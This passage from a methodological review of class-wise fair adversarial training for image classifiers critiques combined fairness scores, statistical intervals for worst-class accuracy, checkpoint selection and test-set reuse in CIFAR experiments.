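FAAL's radius $\tau$ limits how much weight a single class can get. With ten classes and the divergence as printed in the paper, the maximum is 0.10 for $\tau = 0$, about 0.42 for $\tau = 0.25$ and about 0.57 for $\tau = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues use these three values of $\tau$ in turn when they train from scratch.

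Starting with equal weights makes sense because an untrained network does badly on every class, so the differences between class losses contain little useful information. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a network needs some average robustness before it is worth correcting the differences between its classes. The schedule amounts to ordinary adversarial training followed by a long period of fine-tuning.

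Each of the two increases in the radius coincides with a tenfold cut in the learning rate. These cuts limit how much the network can change in response to the new weights, which may protect average accuracy. But the published results for training from scratch include no comparison with a constant radius, so it is unclear whether the gradual increase helps.

The same radius can have quite different effects on different data sets. Zhang and colleagues use $\tau = 0.05$ on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Even this small radius lets one class have a weight of about 0.08, nearly eight times its equal share. A radius of 0.5 would allow about 0.42, leaving little more than half of the total weight for the other 99 classes. Developers should therefore convert a radius into a maximum class weight before reusing it on another data set.

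### Scores that combine both accuracies

Li and Liu, and later Zhi and colleagues, tried to summarise the trade-off in one number. Let $a_0$ and $w_0$ be the average and worst-class accuracy of a baseline, and $a$ and $w$ those of the new method. Li and Liu's score takes the relative gain on the worst class and subtracts the relative loss on average:

$$\rho = \frac{w - w_0}{w_0} - \frac{a_0 - a}{a_0}$$

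With $\eta = 0.1$, WAT raises worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack by 38.7% relative to the baseline and lowers average accuracy by 5.3%, so $\rho = 0.387 - 0.053 = 0.334$.

The score is almost meaningless when $w_0$ is close to zero. On CIFAR-100 under the CW attack, the version of FRL that adjusts only the weights raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, one extra correct image out of 100. Average accuracy fell from 24.87% to 22.39%, a loss of 248 correct images out of 10,000. The resulting score is 0.900, about twice the best score of any method in Li and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiments. The score is undefined if the baseline's worst-class accuracy is 0%, as it was in Pethick and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment.

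Even with a reasonable baseline, the score implicitly counts one point of worst-class accuracy as much as $a_0/w_0$ points of average accuracy. With Zhi and colleagues' adversarially trained baselines under AutoAttack, that is 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, 5.9 on STL10 and 22 on CIFAR-100. Nothing about these data sets suggests that the worst class matters nine times as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The ratio is so high on CIFAR-100 only because the baseline did so badly on the worst class.

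Changing the baseline can also change which model scores higher. In Li and Liu's experiments under AutoAttack, WAT scores 0.337 with $\eta = 0.5$ and 0.334 with $\eta = 0.1$. The baseline for these scores is their own TRADES network, which makes one point of worst-class accuracy worth 2.24 points of average accuracy. Zhi and colleagues' TRADES network has higher worst-class accuracy, so using it as the baseline would lower that value to 2.02 and put $\eta = 0.1$ narrowly ahead.

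Zhi and colleagues' fairness elasticity coefficient has the same faults, because it is the same score in another form:

$$\text{FEC} = \frac{e^{(w-w_0)/w_0}}{e^{(a_0-a)/a_0}} = e^{\rho}$$

The exponential never changes the ranking of methods against a given baseline, but it exaggerates differences between high scores. CODAT gets 2.03 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, where it classified 135 more images of the worst class correctly than the baseline. It gets 2.81 on CIFAR-100, where it classified only one more image of the worst class correctly and had a slightly higher average. The name is also misleading, because an elasticity in economics is one relative change divided by another, whereas this coefficient depends on their difference.

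Both papers also report the variance of accuracy across classes, which doesn't depend on a baseline. Zhi and colleagues treat CODAT's low variance as evidence that it works. But a network that guesses at random has almost no variance, and improving a class that is already above average increases the variance. Under the CW attack, cost-sensitive learning had a much lower variance than WAT, but WAT was more accurate both on average (47.6% compared with 41.6%) and on the worst class (33.3% compared with 31.3%). Li and Liu reject variance as a measure for this reason.

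### Reporting the full curve

Researchers should plot average accuracy against worst-class accuracy for a range of settings, including the baseline, rather than report a single score. Readers can then apply their own class shares and error weights. Many comparisons don't require a trade-off, because one method is better on both measures. For example, in Li and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiments with a Wide ResNet-34-10, WAT beats cost-sensitive learning and both versions of FRL on both measures under AutoAttack, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares only about those two measures.

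A curve also makes comparisons between methods fairer. Li and Liu tested four step sizes for WAT, and Zhi and colleagues tested 20 radii for CODAT, but their main comparisons show each competing method at only one setting. With a different setting, a competing method might have matched the new method's worst-class accuracy, or had higher average accuracy at the same worst-class accuracy. Comparing the curves at equal average accuracy would show whether this is true, if each point includes several runs.

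Fine-tuning an existing network for each radius takes much less compute than training a new one each time. FAAL needed two epochs to change the balance between average and worst-class accuracy in an existing robust network, so ten radii would take 20 epochs, a fifth of a typical 100-epoch run. Networks trained from scratch might give a different curve, so the fine-tuned curve is best used to choose two or three settings for full training. A developer who can't estimate how common each class will be or how much its errors matter can still set the largest acceptable loss of average accuracy and choose the point within that limit with the highest worst-class accuracy.

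## Measuring worst-class accuracy and selecting a model

Worst-class accuracy is harder to measure than average accuracy because it depends on only a tenth or a hundredth of the test images. Taking the lowest of many noisy scores also makes a network look worse than it is, while reporting the best of several networks makes a method look better. A reader can check a claimed gain by asking whether the researchers followed these steps:

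1. Split the data into training, validation and test images, and use only the validation images to choose settings and checkpoints (the copies of the network saved during training).
2. Give every method the same selection rule and the same number of settings to try.
3. Train each method several times with different random seeds.
4. Test the chosen networks once, with AutoAttack or an attack of similar strength.
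5. Publish the number of correct images in every class.
6. Find the lowest class accuracy in each run, average it over the runs, and give an interval for the difference between methods.

### Why the lowest score is too low

If a class has a measured accuracy $a$ on $n$ test images, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For an accuracy of 32% on 1,000 images, this is about 1.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, it is 4.3 points for an accuracy of 25%.

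Suppose all 100 classes had a true accuracy of 25%. The lowest measured accuracy would still be between 14% and 15% on average, because some class would have an unlucky set of test images. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, give a formula for this effect with $m$ groups whose scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest score}] = \mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$$

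The formula is an approximation for normally distributed scores and large $m$, though the paper presents it as exact. In the example it gives about 12%, which is too low. The paper is still correct that adding groups lowers the expected minimum even if the network is equally good on all of them.

The bias depends on how many classes have accuracy close to the lowest. If one class is far below the rest, it will almost always have the lowest score, and there is hardly any bias. If two classes both have a true accuracy of 32% and 1,000 images each, the lower of their scores is 0.8 points too low on average. With ten such classes, the lowest score is 2.3 points too low on average. Worst-class training tends to bring the accuracies of the weak classes closer together, so on CIFAR-10 this bias probably understates its benefit slightly.

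Averaging over several weak classes reduces the problem. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reports the mean of the lowest 10% of classes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because these data sets have few test images per class. In the example with 100 equal classes, this mean would be about 18%, closer to the true 25% but still too low.

### Intervals for the minimum

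The simplest 95% interval for a class's accuracy, the Wald interval, is the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that Wald intervals had close to 95% coverage with about 100 examples per subgroup and lower coverage with fewer. But 100 images aren't enough for a class with an accuracy near zero. If the true accuracy is 2%, the network gets all 100 images wrong in 13% of test sets, and the Wald interval is then from 0% to 0%.

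The Wilson interval avoids this. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% coverage, its limits are

$$\frac{a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Wilson interval for accuracy is 0% to 3.7% when none of 100 images is classified correctly, and 1.6% to 9.8% when four are. The software library *meval* (2025) and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) both use Wilson intervals for subgroup accuracies.

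These intervals are valid for a class chosen in advance but can fail for one chosen because of its score. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) shows this for subgroup effects. In its simulations, an uncorrected lower bound held in only 87% to 92% of cases when the same data were used to select a subgroup and estimate its effect. Guo and He's bound, which corrects for the selection, held in 95% to 97%.

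For worst-class accuracy, the problem affects only the upper limit. A developer can compute a one-sided 95% lower limit for every class and take the smallest. This smallest limit exceeds the true worst-class accuracy only if the limit for the truly worst class does too, which happens in at most about 5% of test sets. For CFOL's 32.0% on CIFAR-10, the smallest limit is 29.6%. Developers often need this number because it supports the claim that every class reaches at least that accuracy under the attack used.

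An upper limit on worst-class accuracy is too low if any one class scores far enough below its true accuracy by chance, so the limit needs a correction for the number of classes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by that number. All ten intervals then hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, and the interval for CFOL's weakest class runs from 28% to 36%. For a CIFAR-100 class with four correct images out of 100, the corrected interval is about 1% to 17%. Shah and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality for their per-class scores. For ten accuracies measured on 1,000 images each, it gives a margin of 5.5 points, compared with about 4 for the Bonferroni interval.

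Another common choice is the bootstrap, which draws test images with replacement within each class, recomputes the minimum, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works well if one class is clearly the weakest, but it can fail with many similar classes because resampling adds more noise to scores that are already noisy. In the example with 100 equal classes, the bootstrap minimum would average about 11%, and the interval would miss the true value of 25%.

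A simple alternative is to split the test set, using one half to identify the weakest class and the other to measure its accuracy. The measurement is unbiased for the chosen class, but that class may not be the weakest, so on average the result is at or above the true minimum. The ordinary minimum is on average at or below the true minimum, so reporting both gives a rough range. Measuring on half the images raises the standard error for a CIFAR-10 class with 32% accuracy from 1.5 to 2.1 points. Using validation images to identify the weakest class avoids this increase, because the whole test set is then available to measure its accuracy.

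### Choosing a checkpoint

The accuracy of individual classes rises and falls during training, so the choice of checkpoint can matter almost as much as the training method. Pethick and colleagues normally keep the checkpoint with the highest average robust accuracy on validation images. They also tried choosing by the weakest class. The table shows average and weakest-class robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set under each rule:

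| Method | Chosen by average | Chosen by weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| Average training with attacks | 51.4% / 23.5% | 49.1% / 28.6% |
| CFOL | 50.1% / 32.0% | 49.4% / 32.6% |
| LCVaR | 51.7% / 24.4% | 51.3% / 24.5% |
| FOL | 51.1% / 23.7% | 49.8% / 27.8% |

The new rule raises the baseline's weakest class by 5.1 points and CFOL's by only 0.6. CFOL's lead shrinks from 8.5 points to 4.0, so more than half of the original gap came from the selection rule. But the baseline also loses 2.3 points of average accuracy, and its average is then below CFOL's too. This rule is worth trying first for a developer who already has checkpoints from an ordinary run, because it requires no new training.

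On CIFAR-100 the same rule raised the baseline's weakest class from 0% to 2% but lowered its 20% tail from 6.5% to 5.4%. The rule may have picked a checkpoint that was lucky on a few images. There are often too few validation images for the rule to work. Li and Liu hold out 30 per class on CIFAR-100. With that many, if ten classes have a true accuracy of 3%, at least one will have a validation accuracy of zero more than 99% of the time. Nearly every checkpoint then has a validation minimum of 0%, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

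Mussard and colleagues compared three rules for choosing training settings, using photographs redrawn in different artistic styles, where each combination of a class and a style forms a group. They chose by average accuracy, by the accuracy of the lowest group, or, as a compromise, by the mean accuracy of the three lowest groups. They trained all the networks on equal numbers of images per group. With 64 groups, the mean of three gave the highest worst-group test accuracy on five of six data sets. On bird photographs it reached 94.2%, compared with 84.2% for the lowest group and 85.3% for the average. Choosing by the lowest group did worst on four of the six. Several differences were within the standard errors, and with 16 groups each rule came first on two data sets.

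These results seem to conflict with those of Idrissi and colleagues, who found that choosing models by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 points or more. The number of groups probably explains much of the difference, because their image data sets have only four groups and the minimum over 64 groups is much noisier. Selecting by the mean accuracy of a few weak classes is therefore sensible for data sets like CIFAR-100, while selecting by the minimum is reasonable for ten large classes.

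### Choosing settings and reusing the test set

Trying several settings and reporting the best also raises a method's score. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of four runs with equally good settings will on average score about 2.6 points above the mean. The best network may really be better than the others, but the comparison is unfair if the baseline had only one try.

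On CIFAR-10, Pethick and colleagues tried four step sizes for CFOL, five settings for LCVaR and one for the baseline. The chosen setting for each method had the highest worst-class accuracy of those tried, and its results are identical to the test results in the main comparison, which suggests that the test images influenced the choice. Averaged over the four step sizes, CFOL's worst-class accuracy is 29.4%, which reduces its lead over the baseline from 8.5 points to 5.9. LCVaR's reported 24.4% looks much less reliable, because its five settings average only 17.9%.

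Pethick and colleagues used the test set to choose the checkpoint for the Wide ResNet-34-10 that beat the TRADES network on the weakest class. They disclose this, and did it to match how other researchers had selected the pretrained networks in that comparison. Selecting both sides' networks on the test set doesn't make the comparison fair if only one side chose its checkpoint and settings with the weakest class in mind. They also used the test set to decide when to stop training in their experiment with unequal class sizes.

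The AutoAttack results for CFOL probably come from a different network than the one in the main comparison. The clean accuracies listed with them are 83.42% on average and 73.9% on the weakest class, while the CFOL network in the main comparison has 83.08% and 68.3%. The listed figures match those of the network trained with a step size of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, whose weakest class had 30.0% accuracy under PGD. The fall from 32.0% under PGD to 20.7% under AutoAttack therefore probably doesn't measure the effect of the stronger attack on one network.

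Zhang and colleagues report "the best results" under AutoAttack when they train from scratch, and they list FAAL as needing no validation set, which suggests that they chose the best epoch using the test images. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) explicitly follows their practice. In the fine-tuning comparison, any bias from choosing epochs this way would mostly help FRL, because Zhang and colleagues took its best result from 80 epochs and ran FAAL for only two. FAAL's lead there is therefore more credible than a similar lead would be when training from scratch.

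WAT uses the same validation images to set class weights and to select a network, so the selected network may do better on them than on new images. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate of its accuracy before testing needs a separate validation set.

### Repeated training runs

An interval computed from one trained network covers only the uncertainty from the test images. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) notes that its bootstrap keeps each method's learned parameters fixed and so leaves out variation from retraining. Repeated training runs scored on the same test set capture that variation but miss the uncertainty from the test images, because an unusually hard set of cat images affects every run.

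In the comparison by Pethick and colleagues, CFOL's mean accuracy on the weakest CIFAR-10 class was about 10 points higher than that of average training with attacks (30.8% against 20.7%, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 2.5 points). With only three runs, a 95% interval for the gain, allowing for unequal variances, extends from just below 0 to 21 points. CFOL with a mixing parameter of 0.7 provides better evidence because its results varied much less between runs, and the interval for its gain is about 4 to 14 points. The improvement is very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

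There are no repeated runs for checkpoints chosen by worst-class accuracy. If the standard deviations are similar under that rule, the difference between single runs has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the remaining 4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Detecting small gains takes many more runs. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a researcher needs about 25 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the larger of the two that Lee and colleagues found for DAFA and WAT, about eight runs of each are enough, but most comparisons in this field use fewer.

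Averaging each class's accuracy across runs before finding the worst class can overstate worst-class accuracy. Suppose cats and dogs have accuracies of 30% and 40% in one run, and 40% and 30% in the next. The worst-class accuracy is 30% in each run, but averaging first gives 35% for each class. Since a developer will deploy one network, 30% is the right figure. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) finds the worst group within each run before averaging. It also compares two methods by taking their difference within each run, and warns that checking whether their intervals overlap doesn't test that difference.

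### The CIFAR-100 claims

Li and Liu claim that WAT improves worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at least 1 point, which is one test image, over every method they compared. The claim covers three attacks, but all three use the same networks and test images, so the results are far from independent.

Zhang and colleagues list these results under AutoAttack:

| Method | Average | Correct images in the weakest class, out of 100 |
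|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 23.57% | 1 |
| TRADES, fine-tuned with FRL | 21.11% | 2 |
| TRADES, fine-tuned with FAAL (four versions) | 21.91% to 23.44% | 2 |
| CFA with TRADES | 24.56% | 2 |
| WAT with TRADES | 22.89% | 3 |
| FAAL | 21.85% | 3 |
| FAAL with TRADES | 23.57% | 3 |

Chance alone could produce all of these minimums. Suppose every network had five weak classes, each with a true accuracy of 4%. The lowest measured accuracy among the five would then be 1%, 2% or 3% in about 86% of test sets.

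Comparing two networks image by image doesn't give stronger evidence. If they have the same weakest class, only the images in that class on which they disagree help show which is better. In the best case for WAT, it and TRADES disagree on only two images, and WAT gets both right. If two equally good networks disagreed on two images, one of them would get both right half the time. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements, even if they all favor the same network. No difference in the table is close to six images, so these results don't show whether WAT or FAAL improves the weakest CIFAR-100 class, or whether either is better than CFA.

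The 20% tail could provide better evidence, but neither paper reports it. In Pethick and colleagues' single runs, CFOL's gain on the tail is about 1.5 standard errors on CIFAR-100 and almost four on Tiny ImageNet, if we treat the two methods' results as independent.

Measuring the weakest class itself would take more test images. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing true accuracies of 1% and 3%, a researcher needs about 770 test images per class for each method. CIFAR-100 has 600 images per class, and a researcher could test on all of them by training six networks, each with a different 100 images per class held out. This takes no more compute than six ordinary repeated runs. The training sets would overlap, so the results wouldn't be fully independent, and the confidence intervals would need a correction such as Nadeau and Bengio's, which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based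 Alignment* uses.
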